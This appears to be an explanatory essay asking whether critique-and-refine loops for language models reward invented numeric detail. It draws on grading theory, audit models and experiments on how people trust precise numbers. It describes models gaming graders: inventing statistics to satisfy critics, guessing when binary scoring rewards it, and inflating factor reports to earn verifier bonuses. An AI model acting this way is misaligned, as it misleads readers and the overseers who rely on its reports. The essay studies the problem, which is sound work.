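# Do Critique-and-Refine Loops Reward Fabricated Precision over Accuracy?

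## What a critique-and-refine loop is, and how precision differs from accuracy

A critique-and-refine loop is a procedure for improving a language model's writing. The model drafts an answer, a critic comments on it, and a model rewrites it using the comments. The cycle can run once or many times. The critic may be a person, a second model, or the same model given different instructions. Companies now build these loops into products that write research reports and business briefs, and users run them by hand when they ask a chatbot to improve its last reply. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that about one in ten of some 159,000 user queries to ChatGPT included a request for revision.

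Critics often ask for detail. A reviewer who reads "sales rose sharply" will want to know by how much, and a writer who knows the figure should supply it. But if the writer doesn't know the figure and the critic can't check it, a made-up number will satisfy the critic as well as a real one would, and perhaps better than admitting ignorance. The question is whether critique-and-refine loops reward invented detail over vaguer statements that are true, and whether they produce more invented detail.

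### How the loop works

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early critique-and-refine loop that later studies often revisit. It uses a single model, M, in every role and changes only the prompt, with no extra training. Given a task x, the loop runs as follows.

1. M receives a generation prompt and the task, and writes a draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x). The sign ‖ means that one text follows another.
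2. M receives a feedback prompt, the task and the current answer, and writes comments: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t).
3. A stopping rule looks at the round number, or at a stop signal in the comments such as a score. If the rule says stop, the loop returns the current answer.
4. Otherwise M receives a refinement prompt, the task and the whole history of answers and comments, and writes the next version: y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t). The loop then goes back to step 2.

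The experiments allowed at most four rounds. Madaan and colleagues included a few worked examples in each prompt to steer the feedback toward being "actionable", meaning that it proposes a concrete change, and "specific", meaning that it identifies the phrase to change. On a task of reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT's score fell from 43.2 to 31.2 when generic comments replaced specific ones. By this standard, "replace 'many' with a percentage" is exemplary feedback because it identifies both the phrase and the change, even though the writer may not have a percentage to give.

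One of the seven tasks was writing replies in a conversation, for which the critic scored each reply out of three on a fixed list of ten qualities: relevant, informative, interesting, consistent, helpful, engaging, specific, safe, understanding of the user, and fluent. The list included specificity and the related quality "informative", but not truth. Madaan and colleagues defined "consistent" as fitting the rest of the conversation in tone and topic. For a fuller review of such qualities, they cite *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which includes an item named "correct". Raters judged whether the reply was correct "or was there a misunderstanding of the conversation", so a reply could pass and still get its facts wrong.

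The drafting prompt included instructions to write replies with the ten qualities, the feedback scored replies on them, and the automatic judge and human annotators used them to compare the final replies. The loop returned the revision with the highest total score from the model's own feedback, even if the first draft had scored higher. With GPT-4, annotators preferred the revised reply in 54% of comparisons and the first draft in 16%. Madaan and colleagues describe the revised replies as more engaging and "generally more elaborate", but they did not measure whether the replies were less accurate.

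This example alone is weak evidence, because a casual conversation about table tennis offers few facts to get wrong. In a separate demonstration, the model's feedback on a web page for an ice cream parlour was to add a paragraph about the toppings and cones on offer. The parlour was fictional, so no detail about it could be false. For a real shop, following the same feedback would require facts, and the loop had no step for looking them up.

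The results on school mathematics are more informative. The loop raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Feedback was the weak point, since ChatGPT's comment on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. A model can detect from the text alone that a sentence is vague, but often not that it is false, so a critic given only the draft is better equipped to prompt added detail than to prompt corrections of false claims.

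In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early research and found the same bottleneck. Revision worked well when reliable outside feedback was available, such as the results of running a program. For general tasks, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself based on feedback it was prompted to give.

Critics in some newer products can at least partly check a draft's claims, so the worry about invented detail, which concerns critics that cannot check, applies less to them. Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, gained a feature named Critique in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude reviews what OpenAI's GPT has drafted, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* (2026). The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand,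 2026) lists tying every key claim to a reliable source among the reviewer's duties. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a loop in which a separate grader compares the work with a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, and the writer revises until the work passes or the rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most).

### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision here means how detailed a statement is, so "47.3%" is more precise than "about half". Accuracy is whether a statement is true or, for a figure, how close it is to the true value. People confuse the two so readily that Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, preferred the word "correctness" for single answers. These two psychologists study how people answer questions from memory, and they call an answer's level of detail its "grain size". One of their examples is John F. Kennedy's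 age when he was assassinated, which was 46.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | "46" | "52" |
| Vague | "in his forties" | "over sixty" |

Vague answers are more likely to be right because more possible values fit them. If the question is someone's age, "between 40 and 60" is right for any of 21 ages, while "46" is right for only one. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off in which coarse judgments tell the listener less but are more likely to be accurate. A critic who asks for a finer answer without giving the writer new information is therefore asking for a statement that is more likely to be wrong.

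Calibration is how closely a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. People can be poorly calibrated. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and accuracy of judgmental estimation*, asked participants for ranges wide enough to contain the true value 95% of the time. According to Ackerman and Goldsmith, the ranges contained it 47% of the time and would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

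Fabricated precision is detail finer than the writer's evidence supports, stated as if it were known. Because the definition depends on the writer's evidence, a fabricated figure can be true by luck. A made-up "47.3%" is still fabricated even if a survey later finds exactly that number.

A precise estimate can be honest even if nothing was measured. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) describes a forecaster who thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Saying "10%" or "pretty unlikely" would look more modest, but rounding discards part of what the forecaster thinks, and ordinary language has few ways to express degrees of uncertainty. Lewis would rather keep the number and say separately how firm it is. For example, "12%, off the top of my head" gives a precise estimate without pretending that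 it was measured.

### The clinic memo

Suppose a memo on health services contains the sentence "many small clinics now take bookings online", and the critic replies "give a precise statistic". The complaint is reasonable, since "many" could mean a fifth of them or four fifths. But the writer has never seen a survey and cannot search for one. From scattered reports, the writer believes the share is between one third and two thirds.

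The writer can invent a figure and put "47.3% of small clinics now take bookings online", give the range, one third to two thirds, or say that it has no figure and keep "many". The last two options correspond to what Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) describe in people who want to avoid errors, who give a coarser answer that is unlikely to be wrong or withhold what they are unsure of. Only the invented figure does what the critic literally asked. Whether it also scores best depends on how likely the critic is to notice that it was invented.

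The range is honest only because the writer has some basis for it. A writer who had no idea what the share was and wrote "one third to two thirds" would also be fabricating, though less precisely.

The critic's request can also help. If the writer had a survey in its notes but left out the percentage, "give a precise statistic" prompts it to add something true and useful. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, published the log of a loop in which this happened. One AI agent wrote a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and a second agent graded it against a rubric. The rubric required a number for demand charges, the fees that utilities levy on peak power use, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating cost. The draft had only called them the "single largest operational wildcard". The grader sent it back and noted that a McKinsey article among the writer's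 sources had a figure in a footnote. The revised brief gave $20 per kilowatt, or $9,600 a month for a 480-kilowatt station. The grader had the same tools as the writer and could open the article to check.

The charging brief and the clinic memo look alike. In both, the critic asks for a number in place of a vague sentence, and the next version has one. Counting figures before and after revision therefore cannot distinguish them. The difference is whether the writer had the figure, either in the documents it was given or reliably learned in training, and an experiment has to control for that. A researcher might, for example, ask for facts that do not exist or withhold the source documents from the model.

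### Two claims to test

The suspicion about loops contains two claims. The first is that when two answers rest on the same evidence, graders give a higher score to the one that adds invented specifics than to the one that stays at the level of detail the evidence supports. "Graders" here covers people, AI graders (language models that score or rank answers) and reward models, which researchers train on people's preferences and then use to score other models during training. The second claim is that loops therefore produce more unsupported detail than the first draft contained, and more than the same model would have written on another try without the critic.

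Either claim can be true without the other. A grader may favor invented figures even if the writer never supplies any, perhaps because the writer was trained to admit ignorance. Or a writer may invent a figure because someone asked for one, even though the critic would have accepted "no figure is at hand". There is some reason to expect writers to comply with such requests. When Lee and colleagues told leading models which checklist items their answers had missed, the models satisfied nearly all of them within five rounds, though they improved little when revising without that feedback. What the critic asks for therefore matters, but those checklists described good answers to solvable problems, so the result may not hold when a model is asked for a figure it lacks.

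No single kind of evidence covers both claims. Theory can show which assumptions would make inventing a figure advantageous, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments on people can vary the precision of a number while keeping the rest of the sentence the same, but models may not share people's preferences. Votes on AI answers reflect real use on a large scale, but detailed answers also tend to be longer and are often better, so a preference for them need not be a preference for fabrication. Tests of AI graders come closest to settling whether graders credit unsupported detail, because a researcher can swap a true detail for a false one and see whether the score changes. They don't show how a writer responds to that incentive. Experiments that ask a model for facts it doesn't have show whether it will invent them, but usually without a full loop. Studies of whole loops directly test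 what loops produce if they use the right comparison. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares revision with feedback to unguided retries, to separate the gain due to feedback from the gain due to trying again. Reports from working systems can show that fabrication occurs in practice, but they seldom include a comparison group or a count of the revisions in which nothing went wrong.

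## What theory predicts when the critic cannot check

The formula below shows when the writer of the clinic memo would gain by inventing a figure. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its inputs are assumptions.

### An expected-score model

Suppose an answer earns credit s for its detail and loses a penalty L if it is false and the critic notices. Let p be the chance that the answer is true and d the chance that the critic notices an error. The penalty then applies with probability d(1 − p), so

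expected score = s − d(1 − p)L.

With L = 1, a penalty cancels all the credit an exact figure can earn. The writer's three options might then score as follows.

| Reply | s | p | Expected score | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "47.3%" | 1 | 0.05 | 1 − 0.95d | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| "one third to two thirds" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 − 0.2d | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "many", no figure | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

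The 5% chance for "47.3%" is generous. If the writer is 80% sure of the range and thinks every value in it is equally likely, there is roughly a 5% chance that the true share lies within one percentage point of 47.3%, and a smaller chance that it matches to the decimal.

When the critic cannot check, d is close to zero and the invented figure scores much higher than the range. The two score equally when 1 − 0.95d = 0.6 − 0.2d, which gives d = 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53, so the critic has to catch more than half of all errors before the range scores higher. With these numbers, admitting to having no figure never scores highest, and it beats the invented figure only when d exceeds 0.84.

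In general, the threshold is

d* = (s_exact − s_range) / [L × (p_range − p_exact)].

The numerator is the extra credit for detail, and the denominator is the extra risk of being wrong multiplied by L, the penalty for an error. Doubling L to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.27. Halving L to 0.5 raises it above 1, so the invented figure would outscore the range even if the critic caught every error. Raising the credit for the honest range from 0.6 to 0.8 also lowers the threshold to 0.27, so it has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

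When the penalty is heavy enough that d × L exceeds 2, "many" outscores the range, and the reader doesn't learn what the writer knew. If the writer has a good survey that makes the exact figure 95% likely to be true, the exact figure scores highest at every value of d.

The calculation uses one value of d for every reply, which is probably wrong, because someone can look up "47.3%" while a broad range is rarely challenged. If the critic checks only exact figures, the threshold falls to 0.42. The critic can also object that a figure has no source, even if it doesn't know the true share. Invented figures never have one, so if the penalty is for lacking a source, the range does better once the critic notices missing sources 40% of the time. Getting the critic to notice missing sources looks easier than getting it to notice wrong percentages, because a missing source is visible in the draft and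 a wrong percentage usually isn't, at least until the writer starts inventing sources too.

Published models of reporting under partial checking give similar results. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a trading agent that gains V if a risk manager approves a rule-breaking trade and loses L if an audit exposes it. Ignoring the effort of writing the explanation, misreporting has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L), which is one half if V and L are equal. In the paper's simulation, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, bad approvals stayed low across audit rates. The traders may have been honest, or the manager's other rules may have kept bad approvals low, including a rule to reject unclear proposals that lacked checkable claims.

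*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer match for a critic who rewards inclusion. A language model reports how strongly each factor in its input influenced its answer, and a verifier with a limited budget checks mostly the factors that the model rated as important. Under that rule, the model's best strategy is to report that nothing mattered, because doing so avoids the checks. Adding a bonus B for each reported factor that the verifier checks creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain by reporting factors that had no influence. Reporting a strength of x for such a factor incurs a penalty of x² and earns B, so the model gains from any x below √B. In an example about hiring, the best strategy is to rate two irrelevant factors at about 0.39 each.

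A critic of drafts could cause either problem, encouraging invention if it rewards detail or vagueness if it checks only the detailed claims. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some checks that don't depend on what the model reports. For the clinic memo, that would mean also asking what "many" is based on.

### Why repeated rounds make it worse

Now suppose the critic comments on missing detail but never on unsupported detail. The memo has ten vague sentences, and the writer has no figures for any of them. In each round the critic flags half of the sentences that are still vague, and the writer responds to two in five of those comments by inventing a figure. Each vague sentence has a 20% chance per round of gaining an invented figure, so the expected number of invented figures after T rounds is 10 × (1 − 0.8^T). That is 2 after one round, 4.9 after three and 6.7 after five. The number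 cannot fall, because no comment prompts the writer to remove a figure.

The way a loop ends can add to this. With d at zero, each invention raises a sentence's score from 0.2 to 1, so a loop that returns its highest-scoring version, as Self-Refine did for conversation, will tend to return the one with the most inventions. Other loops run until the critic accepts the draft. If a writer invents a figure in response to one request in ten, and each request is independent, the chance that it has invented the figure is 27% after three requests and 88% after twenty. Three and twenty are the default and maximum numbers of rounds in the Anthropic loop described earlier, although its grader may be able to check the figure. The requests are probably not independent, because a writer that can see its earlier refusals might repeat them or might invent the figure sooner.

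Even a mildly sceptical critic keeps fabrication from spreading to every sentence. If a fraction h of vague sentences become inventions each round, and the critic gets a fraction r of inventions removed, the fabricated share settles at h/(h + r). When h is 20%, that share is 100% if r is zero, 50% if r is 20%, and 25% if r is 60%.

### What a revision cannot add

Apart from what the critic rewards, there is a limit on what the writer can learn by revising. Let Θ be the true share of clinics that take online bookings, E all the evidence available to the loop, and Y the revised memo. If the truth can affect the memo only through that evidence, a standard result called the data-processing inequality applies:

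I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses "no-minting" for the principle that however many reports a system generates from fixed evidence, together they contain no more information about the truth than the evidence did. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) puts it more bluntly: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

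The critic asks for a precise statistic because the writer used the word "many". It would ask whether the true share was 20% or 70%, so the request doesn't help the writer work out which is right. Extra critics don't help if they all draw on the same evidence. Bara tested this by having language-model agents extract estimates from synthetic documents, then combining the estimates as if they were independent. As the number of reports drawn from one body of evidence rose from 1 to 32, the share of the resulting intervals that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. The intervals were too narrow for the evidence behind them, so their precision was fabricated even though no one had made up a number.

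The limit moves if the critic brings new evidence. The grader that found the demand charge in a McKinsey footnote was adding to E, and a critic with different training might do so too. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost every new system it covers bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as search results or running code. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measured near-zero or negative gains from revision without such a signal.

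Unaided revision can still help, because a first draft rarely contains everything the writer knows. When Lee and colleagues gave two models the full grading checklist and let them revise their own work, each model's score rose by about 44 points. The models could see from the checklist what graders wanted, and they already knew much of that content.

Calculation can also help. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. In the mathematical sense, the message already contains the enemy's plans, but nobody can use them until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore "create usable information" without adding evidence. If the clinic writer's notes give the number of clinics surveyed and the number with online booking, a second pass can calculate an exact percentage without inventing anything.

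A model may also recognise a fact that it failed to recall. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for when a model uses this ability to verify its own answers and shift its output toward better ones. To study how the ability develops, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it (*The Future of Facts*, 2026). The researchers then asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and found three regimes. With too little training data, models could neither produce a fact nor check it. With more, they could check it but not produce it, and with enough, they could do both.

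A loop that proposes several figures and checks each one could help in the middle regime. An obscure statistic about small clinics probably belongs in the lowest, where the critic is guessing too. Checking from memory is also less reliable for figures that change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well, so a critic that checks from memory might approve an outdated statistic.

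Older results also suggest that self-improvement does little for factual accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's average score rises when it filters its answers using its own judgments. Most models tested gained nothing on information retrieval, and any gain shrank to zero within a few rounds of retraining on the filtered answers. By contrast, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found especially consistent gains on tasks with easily verified answers.

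So a loop should help when the writer has the figure in their notes or can calculate it, when the model can recognise it among candidates, or when the critic can look it up. None of these conditions holds for the clinic writer, so a more exact figure in the next draft would have to be a guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of why models guess. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess, and the guess should be specific, because "September 30" can earn the point where "Sometime in autumn" would not. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates,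 none in the right season.

The proof starts from the fact that some answer must have a chance p above zero of being correct. Giving that answer has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. In the clinic formula, this is the case where every definite answer has s = 1, abstaining has s = 0, and both L and d equal 1. Guessing has the higher expected score even though the grader has the answer key and catches every error, because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. So better checking alone would not fix a critic that treats "no figure is available" as a failure.

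Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model as grader, and under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it abstains.

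The same work explains why models give plausible wrong answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. Under idealised conditions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after its initial training on text should be at least about the share that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A percentage from a single survey of clinics is a similar kind of fact. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

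Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs k. Answering has a positive expected score when

p − (1 − p)k > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k).

Answering is worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t when k/(1 + k) = t, so the penalty k must be t/(1 − t). Thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore require penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Stating the threshold lets a model guess freely when the penalty for errors is low and hold back when it is high.

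At t = 0.75, the invented "47.3%" has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8. The range has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, which is better than inventing a figure or giving none. At t = 0.9, the range's score drops to −1, and the writer should give no figure. But the rule gives every true answer full credit, so a writer who can choose how precise to be could answer "between 0% and 100%" and score a perfect 1 at any threshold. Loops need a rule that also rewards precision, such as an interval score, which favours narrow ranges but penalises those that miss the true value.

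Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the safeguard, however, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They answered too often even though the penalty was stated, and would have scored higher by never answering. A stated penalty works only as well as the model can estimate its chance of being right, a skill that *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to train.

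The theory fits a single factual question better than a memo. In open-ended writing, it treats a response with one falsehood the same as a response with ten. It also does not distinguish a near miss from a wild error, or account for hedges that fall between answering and abstaining. Critique-and-refine loops mostly work on longer texts, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

### The assumptions that need testing

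The prediction that loops fill drafts with invented detail depends on several things that no formula can establish.

- Graders credit an exact figure more than an honest range, even when nothing supports the figure.
- Critics miss most false figures, or penalise them lightly. This could fail even for critics who can't look anything up, if a suspiciously exact number makes them ask for a source.
- Critics ask for missing detail much more often than they question unsupported detail. The one-way build-up over repeated rounds depends on this.
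- Writers supply figures they don't have. A language model revising a memo may not be weighing expected scores at all. It might invent a number because past training rewarded that. When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs, commercial models switched almost every time to whichever report the audit rule favoured, but critics of drafts rarely spell out payoffs.
- Writers can tell a figure they know from one they are guessing. If they can't, some fabricated figures are honest mistakes, and changing the incentives will not remove them.

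## Experiments on how people judge and produce precise numbers

The calculation for the clinic memo assumed that graders give an exact figure more credit than an honest range. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions on people, mostly with prices, dates and forecasts. Ordinary readers tend to trust exact numbers more than round ones. But experts can react the other way, and people are fairly comfortable with ranges, so the assumption holds less widely than it seems.

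### Exact numbers earn more trust

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people infer confidence from an exact number when they can't see or hear the speaker. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions, some exact ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"), and estimated how confident each answerer had been. They judged the people who gave exact answers to be more confident.

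In a second experiment, 163 people guessed prices in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, with suggestions from the audience. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that they clearly preferred advisers who suggested prices like "$63" to those who suggested prices like "$60". A suggestion that ends in 3 is no better than one that ends in 0 unless the choice of number indicates something about the adviser.

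Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, changed only the unit used to state a duration. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". In a similar test with 267 people, about a car repair, the difference was smaller, with a gap of 24.8 days for "1 month" and 20.6 for "30 days".

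The wording also affected what people chose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to imagine renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike through difficult terrain. The cheaper device's battery was described as lasting "up to 2 hours" or "up to 120 minutes", and the more expensive one's as lasting an hour longer. When the descriptions used minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, compared with 26% when they used hours.

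Other experiments use anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) found in five studies that estimates stayed closer to a precise number than to a rounded one. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) adapted one of these studies. Participants saw a store's price for a DVD drive, either $29.75 or $30, and estimated what the store had paid for it. Their estimates averaged $4.70 below the precise price and $8.20 below the round one. The difference is 0.82 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large.

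*Precise offers are potent anchors* (Mason, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports four bargaining studies with 869 participants in total, who read an opening offer and replied with a counteroffer. In every study, participants moved further from round offers than from precise ones. For instance, people who imagined selling a textbook to a student moved $10.56 on average from an offer of $20, but only $7.79 from an offer of $19.85 or $20.15. The precision of the offer explained roughly 3% to 7% of the variation in counteroffers.

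The same researchers then had people bargain face to face over a car. The buyer made the first offer in 74 pairs, and about half of these buyers were told to use an exact figure. Sellers' counteroffers were $3,197 away from exact offers and $4,235 away from round ones. But the final prices were $12,932 after exact offers and $13,022 after round ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers who made exact offers had opened about $600 higher, which cancelled most of the benefit.

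These studies look almost too consistent. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, counted 49 published studies of anchor precision up to March 2016, and all 49 found that more precise anchors had a stronger effect. Experiments with a few dozen people per group should sometimes miss a real effect, so the lack of any exceptions suggests that some failures went unpublished. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) also reports repeat tests of 164 papers from the same period, 2009 to 2018, of which about half held up.

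FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one independent replication of the anchoring result, by Chandler in 2023. The replication confirmed that precise anchors reduce adjustment but found no evidence of a further interaction that Janiszewski and Uy had reported. The direction of the effect therefore seems better established than its size.

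### Why listeners read knowledge into detail

Zhang and Schwarz explain their results using the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who argued in 1975 that conversation works because listeners assume speakers are cooperating. A cooperative speaker is relevant and clear, gives as much information as the listener needs and no more, and says only what they know to be true.

For numbers, this means speakers should give only the detail they can support. Zhang and Schwarz give the example of a friend driving over from another city. If she says "I'll be there in 2 hours" and takes two and a half, nobody feels misled, but if she says "115 minutes" and is half an hour late, you wonder what happened. Listeners infer an estimate's margin of error from how the speaker expresses the number.

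This inference is reasonable as long as most speakers are honest, and a small calculation shows how quickly it stops being so. Suppose a share k of speakers know a figure and always state it exactly, while a share f of the others invent an exact figure. The chance that an exact figure comes from someone who knows is then

k / [k + (1 − k)f].

If 30% of speakers know the figure and nobody invents one, an exact answer always comes from someone who knows. If one in ten of the others invents a figure, the chance that an exact answer comes from someone who knows falls to 81%. If half of them do, it falls to 46%, and if they all do, it falls to 30% and the listener can't use exactness to judge who knows. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that trusting exact answers can serve people well in ordinary conversation and fail badly with a writer that always supplies a figure.

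People have some reason to treat precision as a sign of accuracy. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) had 40 people read 40 facts with four-digit answers, then tested them on 20 of the facts. None of the true answers ended in zero, but about half of the participants' answers did, which suggests they were rounding. Within each person's answers, the more precise ones tended to be more accurate (average correlation 0.22) and to come with higher stated confidence (average correlation 0.42). Precision still weakly predicted accuracy after controlling for stated confidence.

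A correlation of 0.22 gives little reason to trust an answer's last digit. Seven of the 40 participants also broke the pattern. They gave exact answers every time, and their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Welsh and colleagues think these people typed final digits more or less at random when they were unsure. In the pilot work, some participants had entered runs across the keyboard, such as "123". Seven people is a tiny group, but they are the closest match in this literature to a writer that always supplies a figure.

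Related work on confidence shows the same kind of honest signalling. In an experiment in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, pairs of people had to agree on an answer. The member with strong evidence suggested an answer first on almost three times as many trials as the member with weak evidence. The results were similar whether the pairs talked in person or communicated by computer, which suggests that people can send this signal through words alone.

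If exact numbers influence listeners through what they infer about the speaker, exactness should stop mattering when the speaker couldn't know the answer. Zhang and Schwarz tested this by telling 128 people that a new car would launch in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the source was the company's chief research officer, people expected any delay to last 17.6 months after hearing "2 years" and 9.6 months after hearing "104 weeks". When the source was a rumour on a fan website, the expected delays were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

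In another study, a power company promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours". People who had read that the company was trustworthy took "96 hours" literally. They put the chance of power returning in the final 24 hours before the deadline at 49%, compared with 26% for "4 days". The unit made no reliable difference to the estimates of people who had read that the company falsified its financial reports.

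In the DVD experiment, half of the 112 participants got the price from a computer program instead of a person. They chose three online retailers and watched the program calculate the average price, which came out as $30 or $29.75, as before. Their estimates were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, so exactness made essentially no difference. The groups had only about 28 people each, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But the gap between the human and computer conditions was statistically significant.

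Exact figures from a chatbot may still influence readers. The program in this experiment was a calculator, which prints the cents whether or not they matter. A chatbot writes sentences and can say "about half" or "47.3%", as a person would. Readers might treat its figures as calculator output or as a speaker's choice of words, and this experiment doesn't show which.

Janiszewski and Uy instead proposed that people move away from an anchor in steps, and that an exact anchor puts them on a finer mental scale with smaller steps. Someone starting from $30 might move a dollar at a time, while someone starting from $29.75 might move by quarters. If this were the whole explanation, it shouldn't matter who stated the number.

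More of the later evidence supports the account in which people infer something about the speaker. Mason and colleagues told 238 people about a buyer who had offered either a round or an exact price for their used car. Those given the exact price thought the buyer had done more research, which partly accounted for their smaller counteroffers. *How and Why Precise Anchors Distinctly Affect Anchor Recipients and Senders* (2017) reports a similar result from three experiments, in which exact offers influenced recipients by making the sender seem competent. Both accounts could be partly right. But to the extent that exact numbers work by making the speaker seem competent, they should backfire with anyone who sees them as a sign of incompetence.

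### When too much detail counts against the speaker

Loschelder and colleagues asked 230 people from outside the property business and 223 German estate agents what they would pay for a house. The asking price ranged in precision from two significant digits (€980,000) to eight (such as €978,781.63). Each extra digit raised the amount the amateurs would pay by about €29,500 on average. The agents' offers rose with precision at first and then fell, and the fitted curve peaked at about five digits.

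A second experiment, with a diamond necklace, found the same pattern for 207 goldsmiths and jewellers, again with a peak near five digits. In both experiments, the direct test of whether the curve bent differently for experts and amateurs fell just short of statistical significance, so neither is conclusive alone. A third experiment ruled out a simple dislike of cents in property prices as the explanation. For a chemical plant, agents would pay €19.6 million when the seller wanted €26,000,000, €22.0 million when the seller wanted €25,750,000, and only €19.9 million when the seller wanted €25,748,637.

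The fourth experiment compared 85 car mechanics with 94 car salespeople. Both groups know cars, but only the salespeople negotiate prices for a living. Everyone stated the most they would pay for the same year-old Peugeot.

| Seller's opening price | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
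| The same price to the cent, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

With the salespeople, an unexplained price to the cent cost the seller about €3,000 compared with the moderately exact price. The seller recovered most of that by explaining that the price was an expert's appraisal, corrected for dealer inspections, a small scratch on the mudguard and long-distance use. Across both groups, people who read this explanation rated the seller as more competent than people who saw only the price to the cent, although they could not check any of it.

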